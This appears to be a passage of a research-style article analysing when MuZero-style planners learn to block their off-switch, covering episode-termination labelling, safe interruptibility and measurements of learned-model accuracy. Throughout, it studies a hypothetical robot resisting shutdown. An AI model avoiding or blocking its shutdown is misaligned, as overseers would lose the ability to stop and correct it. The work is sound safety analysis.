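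MuZero's loss is stricter than this because it compares predictions with records for the particular actions the agent took. The records in which the robot blocks its switch push the model towards the correct value of 9. But these records are rare, so they contribute little to the total loss, and a network with limited capacity may fit them badly. The value-equivalence theorems assume the model matches the required values exactly, and Grimm and colleagues leave the effects of approximation to future work.

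The opposite problem arises when a robot has learned to block its switch immediately. If the set contains only this policy, the model has to give it a value of 9, but no longer has to represent what happens when a robot works with its switch unblocked. Facts about the risk can disappear from the model because the agent avoids the risk so reliably. If the model comes to overvalue working with the switch unblocked, the planner may try it again, and new switch-offs will correct the error.

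Old data can prevent this kind of forgetting. Grimm and colleagues added a store of past policies and their estimated values to MuZero, and trained the model to predict those values too. With 500 million frames of training, this improved the median score across 57 Atari games by a small but significant amount. Grimm and colleagues suggest that replaying old games may have some of the same benefits. In the robot's case, if the store still included the policy of always working, the model would have to keep predicting that policy's value of 5.26, and so retain some information about the switch.

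### Facts that never change a value

Suppose each state splits into two parts, x and y, and the value of each policy in the set does not depend on y. Grimm and colleagues proved that a model can then give y any dynamics and still have the right values. Their proof builds a separate model for each possible setting of y, in which y changes to that setting after every step. For example, if y is the colour of the off-switch, a model in which the switch turns green after every step is as good for planning as one in which it stays red.

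Whether a model can ignore a feature depends on the values of the policies in the set, so it may have to keep a feature that looks irrelevant. Suppose y records whether the operator has left for good. Always working is worth 5.26 with an operator and 10 without one, so a model that covers this policy must keep track of y. Blocking at once is worth 9 in both cases, so the model can ignore y if this is the only policy in the set.

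A feature can also affect values without affecting decisions. With a discount factor of 0.5, the robot should keep working in either case, because work is worth about 1.82 with the operator there and 2 without, while blocking is worth only 1. Proper value equivalence still requires the model to reproduce this difference in the value of work. If a robot has finished its job and has no more reward to earn, a shutdown changes no value, so the model can leave it out.

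A value-equivalent model can merge mechanisms that have the same effect. Suppose the robot can either put a metal cover over its switch or lock the door of the room. Either action takes one step, earns nothing, and keeps the operator from switching the robot off. The robot then earns 1 per step without risk, so each action is worth 9. No policy's value depends on whether the switch is covered or the door is locked, so the model can represent both situations with the same hidden state. *The Value Equivalence Principle* makes a similar point about agents that group states into clusters. Such an agent cannot distinguish two models that predict the same movements between clusters, even if the models differ in what happens inside each cluster.

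The merged model stops working if the operator gets a remote control whose signal is blocked by the metal cover but not by the locked door. Covering the switch is still worth 9. Locking the door now uses a step without removing the risk, so it is worth only 0.9 × 5.26, or about 4.74, which is less than the 5.26 for working. The merged model still gives both actions a value of 9, so a planner that relies on it may lock the door.

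The theorems don't cover this case because the remote control creates a new environment, and the model was value-equivalent only to the old one. Training on new data could teach the model to distinguish the two situations, since a policy's value would now depend on the difference between them. Until then, the robot can correctly value each action in its old environment but doesn't represent why the actions worked.

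### Agents with many goals

So far the robot has had a single reward function. An agent that pursues many different goals has to know more, since a fact irrelevant to one goal may matter for another. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that agents which are good enough at a wide range of goals must contain an accurate model of their environment, even if they were not designed to plan with one.

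Their agents receive a goal and choose actions to reach it. A goal can consist of up to n sub-goals in sequence, and the agent may have a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Anyone who can observe how the agent responds to different goals can then estimate the probability P of any transition with an error of at most

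√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method finds the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ by offering the agent a choice between two bets. In both, the agent must return to s and take action a there n times. The first bet succeeds if the outcome is s′ at most r times, and the second succeeds if it is s′ more than r times. As r rises, a capable agent switches from the second bet to the first, and the value of r at which it switches reveals the probability.

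For an agent with δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most 4.5 percentage points when a transition has a probability of 10 per cent. When the probability is 0.1 per cent, the bound is about 0.47 percentage points, almost five times the probability itself, so an agent can meet the requirement without having learned that the transition is possible. Richens and colleagues also proved that agents that optimise only for the immediate outcome of their next action need no such model.

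In experiments with a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals. The average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments the agent cannot fully observe.

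However, the theorem does not cover permanent shutdown. Both papers assume that the agent can get from every state to every other state, but a robot that is permanently off cannot leave that state. Blocking the switch also breaks this assumption if the robot cannot unblock it. In addition, the method requires the agent to return to the same state many times, which is impossible after the first shutdown.

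Part of the argument might still hold when shutdown is permanent. Cifuentes also uses a simpler pair of bets, in which an event must either happen or fail to happen several times in a row. For the robot, one bet could be that the next working step ends in a switch-off, with probability 0.1. The other could be that the robot works n times with an open switch and is still running, with probability 0.9ⁿ. Neither bet requires the robot to come back from a shutdown. A perfect agent would prefer the second bet up to n = 21 and the first from n = 22, and this change in preference would be enough to show that the risk is very close to 10 per cent. The robot would need a harmless way to announce its choice, such as turning on one of two lamps. This is only a calculation for one example, since neither paper proves a theorem for environments with a permanent end.

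If someone always restarts the robot after a shutdown, and the robot can also unblock its switch, the assumption can hold. The theorem then applies, and a sufficiently general agent has to know how likely a switch-off is, whatever its current goal. Whether it also has a reason to avoid one depends on that goal. In both papers, a sub-goal has to be met immediately, in the next step, or at any later time. A temporary shutdown only delays a sub-goal that can be met at any later time, but it can make the robot fail one that requires a particular state in the next step.

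MuZero is not a general agent in this sense, since it usually learns to maximise one reward function. The theorem therefore does not require it to know more about shutdown than it needs for its own rewards, values and choices. Cifuentes's extension to hidden information has a similar limit, because it assumes that goals refer to the real state of the world, including parts the agent cannot see. An agent whose goals refer only to what it observes may not need to know the hidden transition probabilities.

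Even an agent that meets all the conditions may not understand how its shutdown works. Richens and colleagues point out that a complete table of transition probabilities does not always determine what causes what among things that change in the same step. Suppose a warning light comes on in the same step as the operator picks up the remote control. The light may have alerted the operator, or the remote may have triggered the light. An agent can predict both events perfectly and reach every goal in this building without knowing which is true. If it moved to a building where the light is broken, it would need to know. Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with earlier work on agents that adapt to changed environments, and conclude that such adaptation requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar environment.

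## How can a planner avoid a shutdown that its model does not represent?

A planner chooses an action by comparing predicted values. If switch-offs in the training data have lowered the value of working, the planner will tend to choose something else, even if its model contains nothing that represents a switch, an operator or an ending. The numbers for the robot come from applying the published algorithm by hand.

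### One search, step by step

The robot is at an unblocked switch, and its discount factor is 0.9. In earlier episodes, the robot nearly always worked and occasionally blocked the switch. The records of those episodes mark every switch-off as a termination, and the network has learned accurate values from them.

The first simulation tries working. The dynamics function returns a reward of 1 and a hidden state with a predicted value of 4.74, which is an average over robots that are still running and robots that are off. The search backs up 1 + 0.9 × 4.74, or 5.26. The second simulation tries blocking. The model predicts a reward of 0 and a hidden state worth 10, so the search backs up 0.9 × 10 = 9. The search then rescales these values to 0 for working and 1 for blocking, and most of the remaining simulations go to blocking.

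Some later simulations start with working again and block one step later, a plan worth 8.29. MuZero averages the results of all simulations that begin with the same action, so its estimate for working climbs from 5.26 towards 8.29 but stays below its estimate for blocking at once.

The visit counts then determine the action. Suppose blocking received 40 of the 50 visits. Early in training, MuZero picks actions in proportion to their visits, so the robot would block 80 per cent of the time. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, MuZero raises the counts to the fourth power in the last quarter of its Atari training. The robot would then block 99.6 per cent of the time.

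The search has used only predicted rewards, predicted values and counts, and none of them refers to a switch.

The search has to try blocking at least once. An untried action starts with a value of 0, the bottom of the rescaled range. If the learned policy gives blocking a probability of 2 per cent, its score after 49 simulations of working is 0.02 × 7 × 1.25, or about 0.18, while working can score close to 1. MuZero therefore mixes random noise into the probabilities at the root of the tree. *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues, 2021) gives this noise a weight of 25 per cent, which is usually enough for the search to try an action that has a very low probability under the policy.

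### What would remove the incentive

Blocking would remain the better choice even if it carried a substantial penalty or took several steps. With a penalty on top of the lost step, the robot would still block for any penalty up to 3.74, the difference between 9 and 5.26. If blocking instead took several steps without reward, during which the operator could not act, the robot would accept up to six of them, since 0.9⁶ × 10 is 5.31, which is still above 5.26.

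Whether the robot gets rid of the switch depends more on the discount factor than on how much reward it must give up to do so. With a discount factor below about 0.76, the robot keeps working and leaves the switch in place. With 0.997, the value MuZero uses in Atari, unprotected work is worth 9.74 and safe work is worth 333, so the robot would give up more than 1,100 steps of reward to get rid of the switch.

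Negative rewards reverse the effect. Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each step of work and has no other reward. Always working is now worth −5.26, because a switch-off ends the losses. Blocking is worth −9, so the robot leaves the switch alone. If it could press the switch itself by losing one last point, it would do so immediately. Leike and colleagues likewise warn that an agent can gain either by preventing its shutdown or by causing it.

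The off-switch environment also subtracts a point per step, but ending the episode as soon as the agent freezes would not make interruption attractive there, because the agent would still miss the reward at the goal. If the agent needs four steps to reach the tile, the direct route would average about 19 points, compared with 38 for the route past the button.

### What the records say a switch-off is worth

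The robot's choice also depends on how its engineers record a switch-off. Let B be the value that the training targets assign to the robot's situation just after the switch-off. The value of always working is then

v = 1 + 0.9 × (0.9v + 0.1B), which gives v = (1 + 0.09B) / 0.19

Blocking is worth 9 in every case, because a robot with a blocked switch never reaches that situation. So the robot blocks whenever B is below about 7.89.

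| How engineers record a switch-off | B | Value of always working | Value of blocking at once | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination | 0 | 5.26 | 9 | Block |
| Termination with a penalty of 10 on the next step | −10 | 0.53 | 9 | Block |
| Truncation with estimated future reward | 10 | 10 | 9 | Work |
| The same, if blocking costs nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 | Indifferent |
| Deletion of the whole episode | none | about 10 | 9 | Work |

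A penalty meant to teach the robot that switch-offs are serious more than doubles the advantage of blocking them. A reward for being switched off reduces that advantage. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), mention an earlier proposal by Armstrong to give an agent "compensatory rewards" that cancel the effect of an interruption. For the robot, the right compensation is 10, the value of the work it would otherwise have done. If the engineers gave it 20, always working would be worth 14.7, and the robot would have a reason to get itself switched off.

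Truncation provides this compensation automatically, using the learner's own estimate as the amount. Pardo and colleagues point out that this estimate has to be reliable. If the last recorded image shows an operator's hand on the switch, there are no records of what follows such an image, so the network's estimate is a guess. A guess of 7 would be low enough to make the robot block.

Riedl and Harrison propose supplying the missing rewards from a simulation. When someone presses the button, their method moves the agent into a virtual copy of its surroundings, where it appears to keep working and earning rewards. They also explain that turning off learning when the button is pressed may not be enough, because a recorded trial that stops there still has a lower total reward than an uninterrupted one.

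Pardo and colleagues showed that changing how a learner treats a time limit can change an agent's behaviour. They trained a Q-learning agent on a small grid with one goal worth 50 points and another worth 20, and each training episode lasted at most three steps. When the learner treated the time limit as a real end, the agent always headed for the nearest goal. When the learner instead added estimated future reward at the limit, the agent headed for the more valuable goal. The grid, rewards and learning algorithm were the same in both cases.

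Mixed records are also risky. Suppose a fraction q of switch-offs are recorded as terminations and the rest as truncations. The value of always working is then 1/(0.1 + 0.09q), which falls below 9 once q exceeds about 12 per cent. Mislabelling one switch-off in eight as a termination would therefore give the robot a reason to block.

If blocking the switch loses no reward, truncation makes working and blocking equally good, so the robot has no incentive either to touch the switch or to leave it alone. Its choice then depends on the learned policy, random noise and small errors in the predicted values.

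### Deleting interrupted episodes

Engineers might instead delete every episode in which the operator pressed the switch. In the remaining episodes, unprotected work always earns 1 and never leads to a switch-off, so it looks worth about 10.

The deletion leaves few examples of the robot working with its switch unblocked. If episodes have a limit of 50 steps, only about 0.5 per cent of those in which the robot always works remain. If the robot blocked its switch at the start of one episode in a hundred, about two-thirds of the episodes left in its training data would show a blocked switch.

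The figure of 10 also assumes that switch-offs happen by chance. Operators usually interrupt for a reason, so deleting interrupted episodes removes a particular kind of outcome. The note *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example with two actions. Action b leads to a position worth 1/2, and action a to one worth 1/3 on average, so the agent should choose b. Action a sometimes leads to a good state and sometimes to a bad one. If an operator interrupts every time the agent reaches the bad state, and engineers delete those episodes, then in the remaining records a always leads to the good state, which is worth 2/3. The agent therefore learns to choose a, which makes interruptions more likely.

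Deletion can also happen by accident. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn from rare successes by training mainly on its highest-scoring episodes, though they note that this can bias the agent's value estimates in environments with random events. The robot's highest-scoring episodes would be those that the operator didn't cut short, so training mainly on them would have much the same effect as deletion.

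### Do interruptions reach MuZero's training at all?

The writer Gwern and a sceptical reader debated this in the comments under *[RETRACTED] It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm*, a post addressed to the effective altruism (EA) movement. The reader could not see how an interrupted game would enter MuZero's training signal, since MuZero's rewards depend on the state of the game. It seemed unlikely to the reader that a Go or shogi program could be interrupted during training. The reader also asked whether any combination of moves in an Atari game could cause an interruption.

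Gwern answered that AlphaZero can plan only for the outcomes in its simulator, whereas MuZero learns from its own games and possibly from logs of other games. If any of those games were interrupted, MuZero can take interruptions into account when it plans.

The reader is right about the published board-game experiments, which include no operator. The Atari games have a half-hour time limit, but no move can postpone it. Gwern's claim is about what MuZero could learn from other data, and the robot example supports it.

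The contrast with AlphaZero is less sharp than Gwern suggests, because AlphaZero also has a value network that learns from the results of games. An AlphaZero-style robot could have a simulator that leaves out the switch-off and a value network that has learned from real records. A one-step search would value working at 1 + 0.9 × 5.26, or about 5.74, and the robot would still block the switch-off. It would stop blocking only if it searched at least 15 steps ahead, because the simulator's risk-free rewards would then outweigh the learned value.

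Gwern also argued that deletion could backfire. If a situation never appears in the data but the one just before it does, an agent may be very uncertain about the missing situation's value. A cautious agent might then avoid that situation without knowing anything about interruptions. Gwern described this agent as comparing several predictions, called an *ensemble*, whose disagreement indicates uncertainty.

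Standard MuZero has one network, its dynamics function returns one next state, and its search averages results without subtracting anything for uncertainty. It therefore assigns an unfamiliar situation whatever value the network predicts, which may be too high or too low.

The compressed scale in MuZero's Atari version adds a slight bias towards caution. But this bias would make the robot avoid unfamiliar situations only if the network spread its probability over very different values in those situations, and its training doesn't ensure this.

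Some other planning methods fit Gwern's description much better. Schrittwieser and colleagues contrast their version of MuZero with MOReL, which learns a deliberately pessimistic model from stored data, and MOPO, which reduces predicted rewards where its model is uncertain. They suggest combining such methods with MuZero. A combined agent trained on data without interrupted episodes might well avoid the situations that lead to interruptions.

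Without this pessimism, deletion could have the opposite result. Suppose the network overvalues an action that always leads to an interruption. The robot tries the action, the operator interrupts the robot, and the engineers delete the episode. In ordinary training, the bad result would correct the prediction, but with the episode deleted, the robot can repeat the mistake indefinitely.

### Interruptions that override actions

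Orseau and Armstrong study interruptions that do not end the episode. In their framework, the operator temporarily takes over the agent's choices and makes it follow an *interruption policy*, such as backing away from a cliff. The agent's behaviour at each step is a mixture:

θ × I × (interruption policy) + (1 − θ × I) × (agent's own policy)

The value of I lies between 0 and 1 and sets how likely an interruption is in the current situation. The factor θ starts below 1 and rises towards it during training, so that the agent gets enough uninterrupted experience to learn its task.

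An agent is *safely interruptible* if interruptions do not permanently distort what it learns. Over time, it must learn to act as well as the best agent that expects no further interruptions. It should therefore neither avoid interruptions nor seek them.

One of their examples shows how an agent can fail this test. The agent has a discount factor of 0.5 and can earn 0.9 per step forever by staying in its first state, which is worth 1.8. Without interruptions, also using a second state would earn it 1 per step, which is worth 2. But in the second state, an operator sometimes forces a move that earns nothing. If this happens at least half the time, the two-state plan is worth at most 1.75, so an agent that takes the interruptions into account stays in the first state, where the operator never interrupts it.

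Whether an agent takes them into account depends on how it learns. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both learn Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s, but they use different targets:

Q-learning: r + γ × (highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent really took next

Q-learning's target uses the highest value in the next state, which a forced move does not change, so Q-learning still values each action as if the agent could choose freely afterwards. Sarsa uses the forced move in its target, which lowers the value of actions that lead to interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that Sarsa is not. The conditions include that the agent can reach every state from every other state and tries every action infinitely often. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible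 with a small change: when the operator forces a move, the learner instead draws the next action in its target from the agent's own policy.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves a weaker form of safe interruptibility for an idealised planner that can learn any deterministic, computable environment. No real computer could run this planner, but the proof shows that learning a model and planning with it does not by itself make an agent resist interruptions.

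These results do not cover the original robot, because its switch-off is part of how the environment responds to working and puts the robot in a state it can never leave. If the robot's records include terminations, Q-learning would value working at 1 + 0.81 × 9, or 8.29, on the assumption that a surviving robot will block on the next step. Blocking immediately is worth 9, so even Q-learning would lead the robot to block.

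Richard Möhn tested interruptions of this kind on two programs that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. The episode ended whenever the cart moved more than 1 unit to the right. With these interruptions, the cart's average position shifted left from −0.074 to −0.160 under Q-learning and from −0.056 to −0.116 under a version of Sarsa, as one would expect if both programs learned to stay away from the boundary. But Möhn drew no firm conclusion, partly because the distributions of positions took a long time to settle.

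The off-switch environment of Leike and colleagues lies between these cases because the agent stays frozen until the episode ends. The agent kept trying to move, so Leike and colleagues could treat the freeze as a forced action. This is why Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, could learn to ignore the button. The environment is still in use: *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes it among its tests of language models, and *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* adds text-based tasks, such as a database migration, with similar safety problems.

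Leike and colleagues called Rainbow *off-policy* because it can learn from another policy's data. They called A2C, which pressed the button, *on-policy* because it learns about the policy it is following. Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that this distinction does not determine how an agent responds to interruptions. They trained four algorithms in the off-switch environment. Q-learning and a version of Sarsa that draws the next action from its own policy mostly left the button alone, although the Sarsa version became unstable late in training. Ordinary Sarsa learned to press the button, as did an evolutionary algorithm that searches for policies with high total reward. Both versions of Sarsa are on-policy, so the difference between them came from the action each used in its target.

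The same four algorithms also faced a task where a flask of whisky gives the agent a small reward but makes many of its later moves random. The two that ignored the off-switch also ignored the whisky's effects and drank it, while the other two avoided it. Langlois and Everitt point out that designers can get the right behaviour in both tasks if they record the off-switch as a change to the agent's action and the whisky as a change in the environment.

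### Where MuZero falls

Unlike these two targets, MuZero's value target adds the rewards from the next n recorded steps to a value from a later search. The recorded steps include any forced moves and their consequences. To prevent this effect, Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow with n = 1. With n = 3, it quickly learned to avoid the whisky, as an on-policy algorithm would. MuZero uses n = 10 in Atari.

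MuZero's search has the opposite effect, because it simulates the robot carrying out every action it chooses. To see how the two effects combine, suppose the operator no longer switches the robot off but sometimes pauses it. On each step with the switch open, there is a 30 per cent chance that the operator makes the robot stand still and earn nothing. The engineers record the action on a paused step as "stand still". Trying to work on every step is actually worth 7, while blocking is still worth 9.

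The model learns that working earns 1 and standing still earns 0. If the robot always tries to work and its search looks d steps ahead, the learned value v and the search value V satisfy

v = 0.7 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1 + 0.9ⁿ × V

V = (1 − 0.9ᵈ)/0.1 + 0.9ᵈ × v

The first equation uses the robot's real average reward of 0.7, and the second uses the reward of 1 that the search predicts for each imagined step.

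| Learner | Estimated value of working | Blocks the switch? |
|---|---|---|
| Sarsa | 7.30 | Yes |
| MuZero, n = 10, search 1 step deep | 7.44 | Yes |
| MuZero, n = 5, search 1 step deep | 7.64 | Yes |
| MuZero, n = 10, search 10 steps deep | 9.22 | No |
| MuZero, n = 5, search 10 steps deep | 9.46 | No |
| Q-learning | 10 | No |

MuZero behaves much like Sarsa with a shallow search and more like Q-learning with a deep one. A real search mixes simulations of different depths, so its estimate would lie between these figures. If the engineers recorded the action the robot had tried to take, the model would learn that working earns 0.7 on average. Working would then be worth 7 at any search depth, and the robot would block.

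A deeper search does not help when switch-offs are terminations, because an accurate model still gives 5.26 for unprotected work at any depth.

The Reanalyse version of MuZero runs new searches on stored games with its latest network. In the 2019 paper, these searches supplied the policy target in 80 per cent of updates, and n, the number of recorded rewards in the value target, fell from 10 to 5. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that the policy target no longer depends on what the agent did in the stored game, because it comes entirely from the new search. The value target still includes recorded rewards, but in their experience the benefit of using real rewards seemed to outweigh any harm from relying on old behaviour. For the paused robot, Reanalyse would therefore reduce the influence of old interruptions but not remove it.

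Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained MuZero entirely on stored data. In 44 of 46 Atari games, it did at least as well as the program that had produced the data. A robot trained this way could learn from logs of other robots being switched off, without being switched off itself. But if those logs contained no attempts to block a switch, and the robot misjudged the value of blocking, it could not correct the error during training by trying to block one.

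Reanalyse cannot determine whether a stored ending should count as a termination or a truncation. If the logs record a switch-off as a termination, every new value target near it will still leave out later reward, however much the network improves. If engineers recorded why each episode stopped, they could relabel the switch-offs as truncations and run Reanalyse again. The robot could then learn a higher value for unprotected work from the same data, provided the network accurately estimated the reward that would have followed.

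## How accurate are trained MuZero models where shutdown would matter?

The calculations for the robot assume that its network predicts rewards and values accurately. Measurements on trained models show that accuracy falls as the search goes further ahead and is lowest for actions the agent rarely takes, which would include blocking the switch if the robot has seldom done so.

### Familiar and unfamiliar actions

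In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and 30 on Lunar Lander, where it lands a spacecraft. They also report 20 agents for the Atari game Breakout, although their table of settings lists only ten random seeds. All three environments were deterministic, so the models did not have to average over random outcomes as the robot's model does.

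To test a model, they gave it a real starting state and a sequence of h actions, and compared the rewards it predicted with the real ones:

error = | Σ (k = 0 to h−1) γᵏ (rₖ − uₖ) |

Here r is the real reward and u is the predicted reward. The formula leaves out the network's value estimate after the last step, so it tests the model's predicted rewards but not its predicted values.

Jinke He and colleagues first tested the models on the behaviour policy, which had produced the training data. They looked up to 10 steps ahead in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and up to 5 in Breakout, the same number of imagined steps as in training. Errors were close to zero for short sequences and grew steadily with length, so the models were not fully value-equivalent even for this policy.

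Next, they ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four in the other two games, by how likely the behaviour policy was to take it. In all three games, the error was larger for less likely sequences. This pattern became clearer with more training, possibly because the agents' behaviour became less varied.

They also used models saved at one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other points. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where five steps may be too few for different policies to earn different rewards.

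A robot that has mostly worked with its switch unblocked is in a similar position, because it has barely tried the better policy of blocking the switch first. One can infer that its model would be unreliable about the value of blocking, but not whether its estimate would be too high or too low, because He et al. measured only the size of the errors. The robot would leave the switch unblocked only if its model greatly underestimated the value of blocking.

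Once a robot routinely blocks its switch, blocking is a familiar action. The model's weakness with unfamiliar actions therefore affects ways of avoiding shutdown that the robot has not practised, and is no reason to expect the robot to forget one it uses all the time.

### Cart Pole and predicted endings

In the standard version of Cart Pole, the agent earns a reward of 1 per step until the pole tips too far or the cart leaves the track. He and colleagues do not state which reward they used, but it is reasonable to infer that their agents earned the same. They used an open-source program with mostly default settings, and *Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) gives 500 as the maximum reward in a common version of the task, which fits 1 per step for up to 500 steps.

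If Cart Pole gives a reward of 1 per step until the episode ends, predicting value requires predicting when the episode ends. Two equally long action sequences from the same state can differ in total reward only if one ends the episode sooner. If the fifth of eight pushes tips the pole over, the real rewards add up to about 5, but a model that fails to predict the fall predicts about 8.

The errors could also come from a model predicting a fall that does not happen, or predicting rewards slightly below 1. Under the task's standard physics, a cart pushed steadily to one side from a balanced start takes about nine steps to tip its pole past the limit, so many eight-step sequences contain no ending. He and colleagues do not report errors separately for sequences with and without a fall, so we cannot tell from their results how often the models missed a fall.

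Cart Pole shows that MuZero can learn to avoid an ending, since the whole task is to keep the episode going. De Vries and colleagues counted the task as solved when an agent reached the maximum in ten test episodes in a row. MuZero solved it about 75 per cent of the time, while AlphaZero, which had a perfect simulator, solved it consistently. Although a falling pole is not a shutdown, the training data represent both in the same way if engineers record switch-offs as terminations.

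### Search without the learned policy

To find out how much MuZero's search depends on its learned policy, He and colleagues replaced that policy with one that gives every action the same probability. They also replaced the predicted values at the ends of the search paths with the results of random play inside the model, so that the search relied on the model alone.

This free search worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much less well than the same search with the real environment as its model. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When He and colleagues restored the learned policy to the search, searching did better than following the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

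*What model does MuZero learn?* concludes that MuZero's learned policy both saves time and keeps the search among actions for which the model is accurate. In Cart Pole, after 2,000 training steps, the model's errors were smaller along the paths explored with the learned policy than along those explored without it.

This experiment leaves open whether the predicted values would have kept the free search from failing. That matters for shutdown because, in a shallow search, information about later endings comes mainly from those values. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, by Jessica Hamrick and colleagues at DeepMind, provides evidence from a breadth-first search, which explores all actions equally. The search used a perfect simulator, so the predicted values were its only learned part. Performance collapsed with any amount of search. In Sokoban, a puzzle about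 pushing boxes, the agent did far worse than when it followed its learned policy without searching. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that value errors tend to be larger for actions that the policy rarely takes.

Both the model and the predicted values are therefore likely to be unreliable when a robot first tries to block its off switch. If the learned policy gives blocking a low probability, the search will also rarely consider it. These are inferences from other tasks, but they suggest that planning alone is unlikely to lead a trained MuZero agent to a new way of avoiding shutdown.

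This protection is weaker during training because random noise in the search sometimes makes the robot block its switch, which gives it data on blocking. He et al. left this noise out when they had their agents take the most-visited action at each step. A robot deployed this way would explore less than it did in training.

### What the hidden states contain

De Vries and colleagues studied MuZero's hidden states in Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to get up a hill. The real situation is two numbers, the car's position and speed, while the hidden state had four. Although MuZero never had to predict position or speed, its hidden states preserved much of the layout of the real situations. They also stretched that layout so that situations with similar values lay close together. Two situations with almost the same position and speed could lie far apart if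 the car needed a long detour to get from one to the other.

The researchers then traced two paths through the hidden states for one successful drive. They computed one by encoding the real observation at every step, and the other by encoding only the first observation and using the model to predict the later states. The two paths ran through different regions, and this mismatch appeared repeatedly in other experiments. The original MuZero loss does not penalise it.

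The agents could still plan with their imagined states. De Vries and colleagues tested this by showing them the real situation only at fixed intervals. All versions solved Mountain Car when they saw the real situation every tenth step. With longer gaps most versions got worse, but one, trained with an extra loss that brings the two paths together, managed with gaps of up to 200 steps. These results come from a single run of each version.

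The mismatch would make it harder to test whether a model represents shutdown. Researchers often train a *probe*, a small network that predicts a particular fact from hidden states. A probe trained to recognise a switched-off robot from real observations might fail on imagined states, because they lie in a different region of the hidden-state space. Its failure would not prove that the model had no information about the shutdown.

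In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained five MuZero models, each with a decoder that turned hidden states back into pictures. There was one model each for Go on a small board, the five-in-a-row game Gomoku, and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. The decoder had no consistent effect on how well the agents played.

Board positions were much easier to recover than Atari screens. For recent positions, the decoder put the stones in the right places, but it left out the ball in Breakout and blurred the ghosts in Ms. Pacman. Accuracy fell as the model predicted further ahead, and by step 20 even the boards were blurry. Accuracy was also lower for positions from early in training, which the final agent no longer reached.

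A small warning light or an operator's hand is more like the ball in Breakout than like a stone on a game board. If Guei and colleagues' results carry over, a model could lose such a detail within a few imagined steps, or never represent it clearly, even when it helps predict a shutdown.

### Values after the end of a game

MuZero's search can continue past the end of a game, so its predicted values need to stay correct there. Guei and colleagues used Gomoku to test whether they do.

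They found that the search explores such impossible positions, especially in the last few moves of a game and when it runs many simulations. In one search tree, Black had already won, but the search continued to a position where White had also completed a row of five. The decoded boards became blurry after the end of the game, but the predicted value still favoured Black.

A more systematic test used 500 recent games. The model simulated each one from the first move to the last, then continued for another 100 steps. Its predicted values stayed close to the real result for about 10 steps past the end, although training had covered only five simulated steps at a time. So the model carried the result forward without a rule marking the end of the game.

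This is the most direct evidence so far on how MuZero represents endings, but it comes from a single model of a game whose ending follows a fixed rule and is visible on the board. The robot's switch-off happens by chance, and its model would also have to stop predicting rewards afterwards.

According to Guei and colleagues, MuZero plays well despite inaccurate imagined states partly because its search averages many predictions. In Go, averaging the values from 15 or 30 imagined steps gave much smaller errors than using one value, because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. In Pong, averaging made no difference, since the predictions were consistently too high or too low.

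They argue that random errors that average zero should not stop the search from eventually finding the best action. This is little reassurance about rare actions. If a robot's model underrates every path that begins with blocking the switch, further simulations will repeat the mistake. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, thousands of simulations made the agents play worse, possibly because errors built up along the deeper paths.

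### How much planning adds after training

An agent might also avoid shutdown without planning at the time, if its policy has learned to do so from earlier searches. Hamrick and colleagues measured how much MuZero depends on search at different stages, using eight tasks and a scale on which an untrained policy scores 0 per cent and full MuZero scores 100.

| How the agent used search | Median score |
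|---|---|
| One step of lookahead in training, no deeper search | 46.7% |
| Full search to choose actions during training only | 66.7% |
| Full search to compute policy targets only | 68.5% |
| Full search for both, but none after training | 90.3% |
| Full search for both, and after training | 100% |

Search helped mostly during training. In a separate test on fully trained agents, switching off search lowered their score by 7.4 percentage points. Running 625 simulations per move, many more than in training, lowered it by 4.7 points. Search after training remained important only in Go and Acrobot, a task about swinging up a jointed arm.

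He and colleagues found a larger benefit from search. In all three of their games, agents that searched did substantially better than agents that followed the learned policy alone. The two results need not conflict, because the tasks differed and He and colleagues used very small networks for Cart Pole. They also note that the improvement could have come from the predicted values rather than the model.

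Hamrick and colleagues' results suggest that disabling the planner would probably not stop a robot that had already learned to block its off switch. Giving more simulations to a robot that hadn't learned this would probably not make it start blocking, except perhaps in a task like Go, where deeper searches help.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have mostly examined TD-MPC2, an agent for continuous control tasks such as moving a simulated robot's joints. Its loss belongs to the same family as MuZero's, but also trains the agent's hidden states to match those computed from later observations. Apart from the Gomoku test, no published work appears to have measured how a MuZero-style agent's model handles the end of an episode.

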